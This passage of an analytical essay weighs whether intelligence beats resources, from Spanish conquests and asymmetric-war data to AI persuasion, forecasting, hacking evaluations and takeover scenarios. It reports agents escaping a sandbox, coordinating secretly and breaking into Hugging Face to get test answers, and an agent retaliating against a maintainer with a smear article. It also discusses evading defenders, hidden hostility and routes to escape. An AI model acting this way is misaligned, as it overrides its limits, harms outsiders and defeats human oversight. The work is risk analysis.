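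That reply works better for Mexico than for Peru, where the epidemic and the civil war had done great damage before Pizarro reached the emperor. Even in Mexico, smallpox killed the emperor who had led the revolt against the Spaniards, as well as rulers elsewhere whose successors Cortés helped choose. Disease probably matters even more in explaining why Spanish rule lasted, because the native population kept falling for decades. Kokotajlo accepted that if disease was important, the case would support only the narrower lesson that a moderate lead in technology and experience, combined with general chaos, can let a tiny group dominate a much larger one. This would still be worrying, since chaos is not rare, but the risk would then depend largely on the state of human institutions at the time.

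### Did Europeans have a military advantage?

Many historians have explained Europe's conquests by a "military revolution". They argue that constant war forced European states to develop better guns, disciplined infantry and the taxes to pay for them, which then allowed those states to defeat everyone else. The political scientist J. C. Sharman (2019), in *Empires of the weak*, argues that Europeans had no general military superiority before the late eighteenth century.

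Sharman's earlier article, *Myths of military revolution*, notes that those innovations were missing from European expeditions overseas. In Europe, armies relied on large blocks of musketeers protected by pikemen. The forces that went to Asia, Africa and the Americas were tiny and almost never fought that way. He thinks they succeeded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to strong rulers. In much of Asia, Europeans needed a local ruler's permission to trade. StrategyPage's review of the book, *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, notes that the Ottomans, Mughals, Safavids and Chinese, among others, also built large land empires in the same period.

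Another review of *Empires of the Weak*, in the New York Journal of Books, contrasts Sharman's argument with Philip Hoffman's, which is that competition at home made Europeans unusually good with gunpowder and warships, so they could often dictate terms to the great Asian powers. Sharman's argument is stronger for war on land, and Hoffman's for war at sea. Afonso's fast ships with heavy guns gave Portugal a real advantage over far richer rivals, but mostly only as far as the coast. He took ports that ships could reach and supply, and left the empires behind them alone.

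The later history of India suggests that a weak party's deference, which Sharman emphasises, is a poor guide to what it will do once it is strong. The English East India Company traded there for about 150 years, mostly on terms set by Indian rulers. In 1757 Robert Clive won the Battle of Plassey after secretly persuading the opposing commander to change sides, and the company later gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal. By the 1790s it had more revenue than any other power in India. Its directors had generally wanted trade, not conquest, so this was hardly a long-term plan, but the sequence matches the model in which a growing side does best to avoid an early fight.

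### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that his examples make conquest look easy only because he chose famous conquerors. He argues that it is unlikely to be a coincidence that Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso came from the same small corner of Europe, lived at the same time and attacked three separate regions. He also says he had not heard of Afonso when he began the essay. He predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be similar stories elsewhere, then looked for one.

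This is a fair test of whether other successes exist, but it cannot show how often such attempts succeed, because he was not searching for failures. Several are well known:

- Narváez, the commander whom Cortés had beaten, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men. They lost contact with their ships, ran short of food and came under attack from skilled archers. They ate their horses and built boats to escape. Four men reached Mexico, eight years later.
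- Hernando de Soto, a veteran of Peru, took over 600 men through what is now the south-eastern United States from 1539. He found no empire and died on the way, and about half of his men got out.
- The Maya of Yucatán had no single ruler to capture. They drove off the first Spanish landing in 1517 and several later attempts, and the last Maya kingdom held out until 1697.
- In Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, in 1553. Their leader, Lautaro, had been Valdivia's servant and knew how the Spaniards used horses. A second governor died in battle in 1598, after which the Spanish lost all their towns south of the Biobío River. Spain recognised the frontier in 1641, and the Mapuche stayed independent until the Chilean army conquered them in the 1880s.

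When someone asked about failures after his talk, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He added that the Aztec and Inca empires were the only big ones there, so the Spanish had not repeatedly tried and failed to conquer empires. He made the same point about the Portuguese, since there was only one Indian Ocean for them to try to conquer.

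The reply explains the failures of Narváez and de Soto quite well, since they found no empire to take over. It does not explain the Mapuche's repeated victories over men with the same equipment and much of the same experience as Pizarro's. Portugal also failed elsewhere. Chinese fleets drove its ships away from the coast near Guangzhou in the early 1520s, and a Moroccan army destroyed a Portuguese army and killed the Portuguese king in 1578.

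The contrast between Peru and Chile suggests that the structure of a society can matter more than its size. The Inca empire had a single ruler whose orders people obeyed even when he was a prisoner, so Pizarro could take control of millions by seizing him. The Mapuche had many local leaders and chose commanders for a particular war, so killing or capturing one of them did little to end the fighting. They also had time to adapt, and within a generation or so they were fighting on horseback.

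These failures are consistent with Kokotajlo's claim, which is only that such conquests are possible "occasionally". But they suggest that a modest advantage is much less reliable than it appears from his three cases alone. Still, a simple success rate would understate the danger to the defenders, because Spain could send one expedition after another, while an empire that lost once did not get a second try.

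### Two centuries of unequal wars

Using a complete list of wars avoids the problem of selecting only famous ones. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied wars since 1800 in which one side had far more material power. He measured power by multiplying each side's population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because powerful states usually have commitments elsewhere, and included the war if the ratio was still at least five to one.

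In 1965, during the Vietnam War, the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, and North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 troops. The Americans had roughly ten times as many of each, so multiplying the two ratios gives about 100, or 50 after halving. Multiplying makes gaps look larger than they are. A country with just over three times as many people and three times as many troops as its enemy also qualifies, because the product is more than ten.

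The 2005 book that grew out of the article, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, counts 200 such wars up to 2003. The stronger side won 71.5% of them, but its success rate fell steadily:

| Period | Number of wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 80% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 49% |

A 71.5% success rate means odds of about 2.5 to one, which is low for a side with at least ten times the material power before halving. If the two sides were equally skilled on average, r in the contest success function would be at most about 0.4, so the odds of winning would grow more slowly than the square root of the ratio of material power. Other advantages could then matter a lot. But this estimate of r is probably too low, because the measure of power includes everything a state could use in a war, and strong states often use only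 a small part of it. Arreguín-Toft also counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, which lowers the estimate further.

He argues that the result depends mainly on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces. An indirect strategy aims to break the enemy's will to fight. It includes guerrilla warfare by the weaker side and what he calls barbarism by the stronger side, meaning systematic violations of the laws of war, such as attacks on civilians. If both sides use the same kind of strategy, nothing shields the weaker side from the stronger side's power. If they use different kinds, the war drags on, and the stronger side's public or leaders may lose patience.

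The stronger side won 76% of the wars in which both sides took the same approach, but only 37% of those in which they took opposite approaches. Wars in which the sides took opposite approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years compared with 2.7.

This is a large difference, though cause and effect are hard to separate. When a war involved several strategies in turn, Arreguín-Toft classified it by the last one. A weaker side that loses quickly in open battle may never get the chance to start a guerrilla campaign, so some of the guerrilla wars on his list are there because the weaker side had already survived. He also counted unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, which makes long wars look better for the weaker one.

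### Why the stronger side started losing

Arreguín-Toft also attributes the decline in the table to strategy. After the Second World War, insurgents in many countries copied Mao Zedong's long guerrilla campaign in China, while American, European and Soviet armies trained for tank battles against each other. The share of wars in which the two sides took opposite approaches rose from 6% in 1800–1849 to 22% in 1950–1998.

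On this definition of strategy, that change accounts for only about a sixth of the decline. If the stronger side wins 76% of same-approach wars and 37% of different-approach wars, an increase in the share of different-approach wars from 6% to 22% should have lowered its overall success rate from about 74% to 67%. The actual rate fell from 88% to 49%.

Lyall and Wilson, in *Rage Against the Machines*, propose a different explanation, using data on 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005. States routinely defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century but increasingly failed to in the twentieth, mainly, they argue, because armies mechanised after the First World War. Soldiers who travel in vehicles learn less about the people around them, so they find it harder to tell insurgents from civilians and to reward or punish the right people. If they are right, armies lost wars partly because they bought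 more powerful equipment, and an extra resource can make a side less effective when it cuts off the information needed to use force well.

Over the same period, nationalism also spread, modern rifles became easier to get, and the United States and the Soviet Union armed each other's enemies. A few dozen wars per period are too few to separate the effects of all these changes statistically.

Measuring strength is another problem. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) tested the standard ratio that political scientists use to compare two countries' military power. It was barely better than random guessing at predicting how military disputes ended. Many of these disputes were minor clashes that neither side won, so the result does not show that military power is unimportant. Using machine learning on the same underlying data, they built a measure that predicted outcomes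 about ten times as well. Material resources evidently do matter, but a simple ratio captures their effect poorly. A victory by the side with the lower number is therefore weak evidence that something other than resources decided the war.

### What a win by the weaker side says about intelligence

Arreguín-Toft counts the Second Opium War, in which Britain and France defeated China, as a loss for the stronger side, presumably because China had an enormous population and a large army. His measure leaves out the far better weapons of the British and French, who had steam-powered gunboats and superior artillery. They also had much more industry behind them, so their victory is not an example of skill overcoming greater resources.

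Even where the measure is fair, the weaker side often has an easier task. North Vietnam only had to keep fighting until the Americans decided that the war was no longer worth it, much as a player at odds chess may only need a draw. Arreguín-Toft thinks that American forces had beaten North Vietnam militarily by 1969, but they still left four years later, largely because American voters had turned against the war. Andrew Mack had earlier offered a general explanation based on determination, which is separate from intelligence: the weaker side will put up with more because it is fighting for survival and the stronger side usually isn't.

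Skill played some part in Vietnam. The North's leaders studied their early battles, concluded that they would nearly always lose in the open, and had their troops stay so close to American units that the Americans could not safely call in artillery or aircraft. They also put more effort into guerrilla warfare. All of this took intelligence, but choosing guerrilla war is not by itself a sign of it, since many insurgents had no tanks and simply followed Mao's example. No dataset of wars separately measures how well each side's leaders reasoned, in the way that armies test their recruits. Without such a measure, inferring skill from victory would be circular.

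The statistics therefore support only the point that a large lead in people and soldiers is often not enough to win, which leaves room for better strategy, diplomacy and information to change the result. For the overriding claim to hold, intelligence must also be what changes the result, even when the gap in resources is much larger than in most of these wars.

Arreguín-Toft's analysis gives a reason for caution about hoping to resist a hostile AI system as guerrillas have resisted empires. Guerrillas depend on places to hide and on civilians who feed and inform them, so they usually need an enemy that holds back from attacking those civilians. In the Caucasus, Russia overcame decades of resistance partly by cutting down the forests that sheltered the fighters. He also found that brutality tends to backfire on a state that wants to govern the survivors, as France discovered in Algeria. An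 AI system that had no use for the survivors would not face that problem.

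## Present AI systems against human opponents

Researchers can measure a present AI system's skill before a contest, which they could not do with the generals of past wars. But most of these contests are single tasks, such as a ten-message conversation or a forecast, and the losing side cannot change the rules, call for help or switch the machine off. In a sustained conflict, people would try all of these. An AI system's victory in a task supports the equal-resources claim for that task, but is weaker evidence about opponents who know they are under attack and respond.

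Two of the tasks are especially useful because sceptics made predictions about them in advance. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology that people can keep under control, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They reasoned that chance decides so much in these areas that people are already close to the best possible performance. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, claims that both predictions "are already being falsified".

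### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which 6,923 members of the public held nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with either an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

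The human persuaders had every reason to try hard. The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group had come through a four-round tournament that began with 1,154 people. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much further the AI systems moved it:

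| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours being coached with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their results improved so little that the change could have been due to chance. Across the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

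The lead seems to have come from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems replied almost at once with 294 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI systems write at roughly the debaters' length and pace, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared (an estimated difference of 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7). Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and the number of these claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation under these limits. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

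When messages were limited to the same length and pace, the AI systems lost their whole advantage and argued about as well as a champion debater. Whether they count as more intelligent depends on whether the comparison fixes the time or the number of words. Speed would still help an AI system in a real conflict. But the result also fits the evidence from odds chess, where people did much better when they had longer to think. A parliament or a court could fairly easily limit the length and pace of messages, but a social media site would find it harder.

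The experiment may have exaggerated the gap a little, because the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. It also took place in writing between strangers, whereas canvassers usually work face to face.

A bigger difference from real disputes is that the AI and human persuaders never argued against each other. Each talked to different members of the public, who heard only one side. In an argument over whether to shut down an AI system, people would hear the other side's replies, and would probably know that the system had a stake in the answer. The effects had also faded when the researchers asked the same people again in September 2026, five to ten months later. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A persuader who wants to keep people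 on its side for a year has to keep talking to them, which an AI system could do far more cheaply than a canvassing firm.

### Against their own interest?

In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

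This does not meet the terms of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. They had already objected to an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity willingly, they argued, so the test is weak evidence about whether people could be persuaded to do something dangerous. A gift of up to £1 is even weaker evidence, and changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice.

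Two older studies come closer, but each satisfies only half of the prediction. In 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct answers in a quiz while a partner tried to steer them towards particular answers, some of them wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than human partners at talking people into wrong answers, which cost them money. But the human partners were ordinary online workers with a cash incentive and no special training. In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent deceptive emails to 101 volunteers. Emails written by human experts got 54% of recipients to click on a link, as did emails from an automated AI system, compared with 12% for generic spam. These human opponents were trained, but the AI only matched them, and clicking on a link is a fairly minor mistake.

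*AI is Not Normal Technology* relies instead on a study in which GPT-4 usually out-argued people in online debates, but those people were not trained persuaders either. It also cites suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. These deaths are reason enough to worry about what chatbots say to vulnerable people, but they cannot show whether an AI system is more persuasive than a trained human manipulator, because nobody knows how much the conversations contributed or how often such a manipulator would have had the same effect.

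The persuasion prediction has therefore not been refuted, mostly because nobody has tested it as stated, and an ethical experiment on serious self-harm or ruin is hard to imagine. The reasoning behind it looks weaker, because an AI system moved opinion 50% further than champion debaters did, which shouldn't have been possible if expert humans were already near the limit of persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people resist much harder when their own interests are at stake, which is plausible.

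### Forecasting

The evidence on forecasting has changed quickly. Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events, employs professional forecasters with strong records. In February 2026, it announced that these professionals were still ahead of AI systems and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

The best test of the prediction is a tournament that Metaculus ran from January to April 2026, because it had a human team in it. Ten professionals answered 99 questions on politics, business, science and other subjects, without showing the bots their forecasts. Metaculus combined their answers into one team forecast and compared it with the combined forecast of the ten bots that had done best on other questions. A score below zero means the bots were less accurate:

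| Tournament | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The professionals won both contests, but their margin in the second was so small that the bots may have been as good or slightly better. The professionals were more accurate on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Ranked individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

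The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to anyone. In the spring edition, humans took the first two places and an AI came third, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. An AI won the next edition on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth in a field of hundreds, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Winning took little money. The AI's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and he beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

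The cup had no team of professionals, and its human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, an essay by a forecaster who works with one of the start-ups, calls these tournaments closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests. The forecaster had written only a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best people on political questions.

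A third comparison, in forecasting, provides the strongest case for the AI systems but has the most disputed method. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores all date from one exercise in 2024, so the systems were being compared with people who were no longer taking part. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, but its objection is fair because comparing forecasts of different events requires a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time.

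Another problem is that, on some questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current prediction-market price, which is already a good forecast. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 AI and human forecasters tested by 11 August. After he allowed for the number of tests, none had reliably beaten the price, and 442 had done worse than they would have by copying it. AI and human forecasters may be level on those questions partly because both copied the price well.

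Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, taken literally, has held so far. No AI has clearly beaten a team of trained people in a live contest, and the tournaments mix geopolitics with questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver. But the prediction is close to failing, because the gap between the bots and the professional team shrank from wide to barely detectable in about a year, and the bots in the spring tournament used models that are already out of date. A more direct test is under way at Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts from three AI companies with experts' forecasts of the same political events, many of which are still to come.

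Drawing level with human forecasters could mean that both sides have reached the limit of what anyone can foresee, or that AI systems are still improving and are now passing the human level. Another year or two of forecasting tournaments should show which explanation is right. AI systems can also practice in a way no person can. A developer can wipe a system's memory, give it only the information available before some past event, and make it forecast the same event repeatedly until it improves.

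Someone in a conflict also needs a different kind of forecast from the ones in these tournaments, because predicting how others will respond to a particular action matters more than predicting what they will do in general. An example is "If we do this, will the government shut down the data centre?" *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, another of Alexander's essays, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year before he wrote, and that researchers in the field still think them worse than the top superforecasters. If so, present systems are better at predicting events around them than the effects of their own actions.

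### Negotiation

The board game Diplomacy was for years the main test of AI bargaining. Seven players make private, non-binding deals and then reveal their moves at the same time. In 2022 Meta entered Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning system, in 40 online games against 82 people who did not know it was a machine. Cicero took 25.8% of the points on average, compared with an equal share of 14.3%. Under the contest success function, this makes it about twice as skilled as its average opponent, a lead of around 130 Elo points. It ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game.

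Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen further games with Cicero in 2024 and found that it consistently beat people through better tactics, although its human opponents were better at lying and persuading. Its tactics were strong enough to make up for mediocre diplomacy. Meta's games also allowed only five minutes for each round of talks, which suited a program that could write to six people at once.

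Much of the later work on AI negotiation tests language models against each other, which reveals little about how they would do against people. An informal exception is a small shop that Anthropic had Claude run in its office in 2025. The staff talked it into discounts and free goods, and it sold some items at a loss. Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* later got a newer version to give its stock away.

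The customers could come back, share what they had learned and try tactics that had worked for colleagues. Claude had to deal with all of them and often forgot what it had learned. The shop was therefore closer than a single conversation to a sustained contest with people who respond, and the people won easily. However, Claude's makers had trained it to be helpful, and a shopkeeper that tries to please everyone will lose money however intelligent it is. Another limitation is that both trials used models from 2025.

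### Simulated attacks on computer networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built practice networks to measure how well advanced AI systems can hack. One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking full control of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

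*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a month later, a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, that increase could be luck. But the newer version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that network before.

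Neither result involved human opponents. AISI says that its networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It planned to build networks with defenders.

Defenders could change the results a great deal, because an attack with many steps gives them many chances to notice it. Suppose they have a 10% chance of spotting each step and always stop an attack that they spot. The attacker then has a 0.9³², or about 3%, chance of completing all 32 steps. If it cuts the risk of being spotted to 2% a step, its chance rises to 52%. Modest improvements in stealth or monitoring can therefore change the odds a lot. An attacker who can try a hundred companies can also succeed even if only one of them is careless.

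### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models attacked a real company with real defenders. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in an environment that was meant to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls isolating them, compromised part of OpenAI's own research systems and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The model mainly responsible was an unreleased OpenAI research model, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards.

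According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to examine the agents' behaviour, but only from 7 to 13 July. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they were not supposed to have. It also found that about 700 had joined the attack.

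The agents do not seem to have wanted to harm Hugging Face. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been searching Hugging Face's data for answers to the test they were taking, and quoted an employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR later concluded that the agents mostly wanted to understand how the test's scoring worked. On either account, the break-in was a means to an ordinary goal, much as in Russell's example of the coffee robot.

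People found out in this order:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | The behaviour that led to the attack appears in OpenAI's research environment |
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

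The date in May comes from the news site CyberScoop, which adds that OpenAI considered the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Hugging Face noticed the incident before OpenAI did. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials after its internal investigation, it learned that they were already cancelled. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs of models breaking out of their test environments, and that the agents had also got into other companies' systems.

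OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the safeguards in the company's public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. That may be true, but the most capable model was the one running without those safeguards.

The agents won in the sense that they got into a defended network. OpenAI had given them a great deal of computing power for another purpose, so their success does not show that intelligence can make up for a lack of resources. They also had the advantage of surprise, because nobody at Hugging Face knew a test was going on. Once people knew, they could cancel credentials and stop the programs because they still controlled the machines.

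It is less clear what would have happened if the agents had been trying to stay. They were trying to get a test result, and had no obvious reason to hide copies of themselves, wait for a better moment or turn people against each other. The defenders still took days to connect the attack with its source. Agents trying to survive could have used those days to copy themselves to computers that neither company controlled, if they had the skill, and cancelling a few credentials would then not have removed them.

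### A maintainer who said no

In a much smaller incident in February 2026, an AI agent submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. The code was an ordinary attempt to make the program run faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, rejected it because the project wanted a person to take responsibility for each contribution. The agent then researched him and published an article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity.

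Shambaugh and the other maintainers decided whether to accept the code, so the agent could not win just by arguing better. It could only make refusing unpleasant. It failed and later apologised, but Shambaugh had to spend time defending his reputation against an opponent that could write another article in a minute. Someone with less experience, or with something to hide, might have given in.

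## Could AI systems overcome humanity as a whole?

No AI system has tried to take control from humanity, so there is no record of how such an attempt ends. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get a test result, and they ran on machines that people controlled. To assess a much larger conflict, writers imagine how it might go and look for the step at which one side would fail, or they ask experts for probabilities. A scenario can show what an outcome depends on, but it is poor evidence of how likely the outcome is, because each added detail makes the scenario easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as described.

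### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes the version of the case that assumes the least intelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, he leaves aside why AI systems would want to fight. He supposes that for some odd reason people keep building systems that plan and do research about as well as people, and that these systems work together to overthrow humanity. He argues that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone without being smarter than people.

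His argument relies on training an AI system taking far more computing than running it. When training ends, the developer can use the same computers to run copies. The number of copies that could run for a year is:

N = C / (f × 3.15 × 10⁷)

Here C is the number of calculations that training took, f is the number each copy needs per second, and 3.15 × 10⁷ is the number of seconds in a year. Karnofsky takes his estimates from a report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. He assumes the first system able to do anything a person could do remotely from a computer appears around 2036, and arrives at several hundred million copies. For example, 10³⁰ calculations for training and 10¹⁴ per second for each copy would give about 320 million copies.

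Karnofsky compares this many copies to over 100 times the American armed forces, including reserves, and to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also work continuously, whereas someone with a 40-hour week works less than a quarter of the time, so 320 million copies would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion full-time workers. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

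The number of copies depends heavily on f. Developers now often get better results by letting a system do more calculation on each problem. If that made each copy need 100 times as much computing power, there would be about three million copies instead of 320 million. That would still be an enormous staff for one organisation, but it would be far smaller than the human population until many more computers were built.

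Karnofsky's argument does not depend on the overriding claim, because in his scenario the AI systems end up with more workers and more money than people have. Their several hundred million copies would also far outnumber the people who worked on the Manhattan Project, which answers Grace's objection that one clever system could not match it. One of Patel's readers similarly replied to his post that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and share its memories.

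It remains unclear whether so many systems would act as one side. In July 2026, 1,200 agents pooled their efforts, contrary to their developer's intentions. This makes such coordination more plausible among one company's models, but it is much weaker evidence about systems from rival companies with different goals. Copies of one system may also share blind spots, as copies of KataGo do, so a trick that worked on one might work on them all.

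### Speed, invention and patience

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI system to have advantages, such as speed, that no number of human-level copies would give it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which fire perhaps a hundred times a second. Even if a machine needed a thousand switches to do the work of one firing, it could think at least 10,000 times as fast as a person and do a year's thinking in less than an hour.

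They also expect a superintelligence to invent technology that people could not prepare for because they would not know it was possible. In a 2023 *Time* article, Yudkowsky compared the conflict to "the 11th century trying to fight the 21st century". A medieval general could plan for sharper swords and taller siege towers, but not for radio or aircraft.

Inventing things takes more than thought, however. Suppose a new technology would take people ten years to develop, with eight spent thinking and two spent building and testing. A mind 10,000 times as fast would finish the thinking in about seven hours, but the project would still take two years. That is only five times as fast overall, and thinking even faster would make little difference. Grace gives medicine as an example of a field where thinking is not the main bottleneck. A better designer might need fewer tests or replace some with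 simulations, and nobody knows how far that could go. Factories and laboratories are also harder to hide than thoughts, so people would have the best chance of noticing the project during building and testing.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a misaligned system that expected to lose an open fight would behave well until it expected to win. Its good behaviour would therefore be weak evidence of its aims, and the first clear sign of hostility might come too late to stop it.

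Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares AI systems to a population on the edge of revolution, which mostly avoids isolated and hopeless attacks until it sees a chance to rise together. There might be scattered incidents, but people would keep using AI because it was so useful. Meanwhile, the systems would need somewhere to operate that people could not shut down. They might get this from human allies who owned property for them, from companies that believed their systems were doing ordinary work, or from a government that wanted their help.

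This part of his case depends at least as much on what people do as on what the systems can do. The systems would have to fool, bribe or frighten many owners, employees and officials for a long time, without enough of the others telling each other what they had noticed. That has happened in human conspiracies and frauds, though we know only about the ones that were eventually exposed.

### What AI systems need from people

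Present AI systems depend on people for almost everything physical. People run the power stations, mine the metals and replace the broken parts. Nearly all of the most advanced chips are made in Taiwan with machines from a single Dutch company, and both the chip factories and that company depend on thousands of suppliers. If a system destroyed human society while it still depended on people, its computers would soon stop working.

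Needing human workers is a good reason to doubt that a capable AI system would try to kill everyone early on, but a weaker reason to think that it could not take control. Rulers have always depended on the work of the people they rule. The Spanish conquerors of Mexico, for example, lived on food that local people grew. Stopping the system by refusing to work would depend on whether people could all refuse at once, even though many of them would need the electricity too. The system would also need people less as robots improved, and people are already trying to build robots that can do this work because it would be profitable.

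Grace also points out that rights, money and trust all bring power, and that AI systems may have little of any of them.

Without legal rights, a system may struggle to trade or take part in politics. A person or a company could act on its behalf, but would then hold the legal power and might keep it. Payment for the system's work also normally goes to its owner. Grace suggests that a system might gain influence anyway, for example by writing advertisements and slipping in something that serves its own aims. AISafety.info cites the precedent of Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin, who made billions without anyone needing to know that he or she was human. The case shows that an anonymous party can become rich, but Nakamoto appears never to have spent the fortune, so it doesn't show that such a party can use the money to gain control.

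Grace argues that an employer who cannot tell what an AI system values has a reason to choose someone else, even if the system would behave perfectly. She presents this lack of trust as a disadvantage that can be outweighed. An employer will accept the risk if the system is much better or cheaper than the alternatives, and once some employers accept it, their competitors may have little choice but to follow.

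### Capability without power

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to argue more generally that people can keep control. They distinguish a system's capability, or what it can do, from its power to change the world around it, and they think the idea of superintelligence confuses the two. In their view, people became powerful by using tools and can go on using them while limiting what the tools may do.

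A later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. A medical program might diagnose illness better than any doctor and still be unable to prescribe a drug until a regulator allowed it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend ordinary engineering controls: giving each program only the access its task requires, monitoring and auditing what it does, and cutting it off automatically when something looks wrong. For critical software, they also recommend requiring a mathematical proof that it does what its designers specified. They say that achieving control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

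A system can be capable without being powerful, like a brilliant prisoner in a locked cell. But the limits on an AI system are made of people, institutions and software, and a very capable system may be able to persuade people, pay them or find a flaw in the software. Its owners may also remove the limits themselves because the system is earning them money. To hold against a system far better than people at nearly everything, the limits would have to withstand the skills it was best at.

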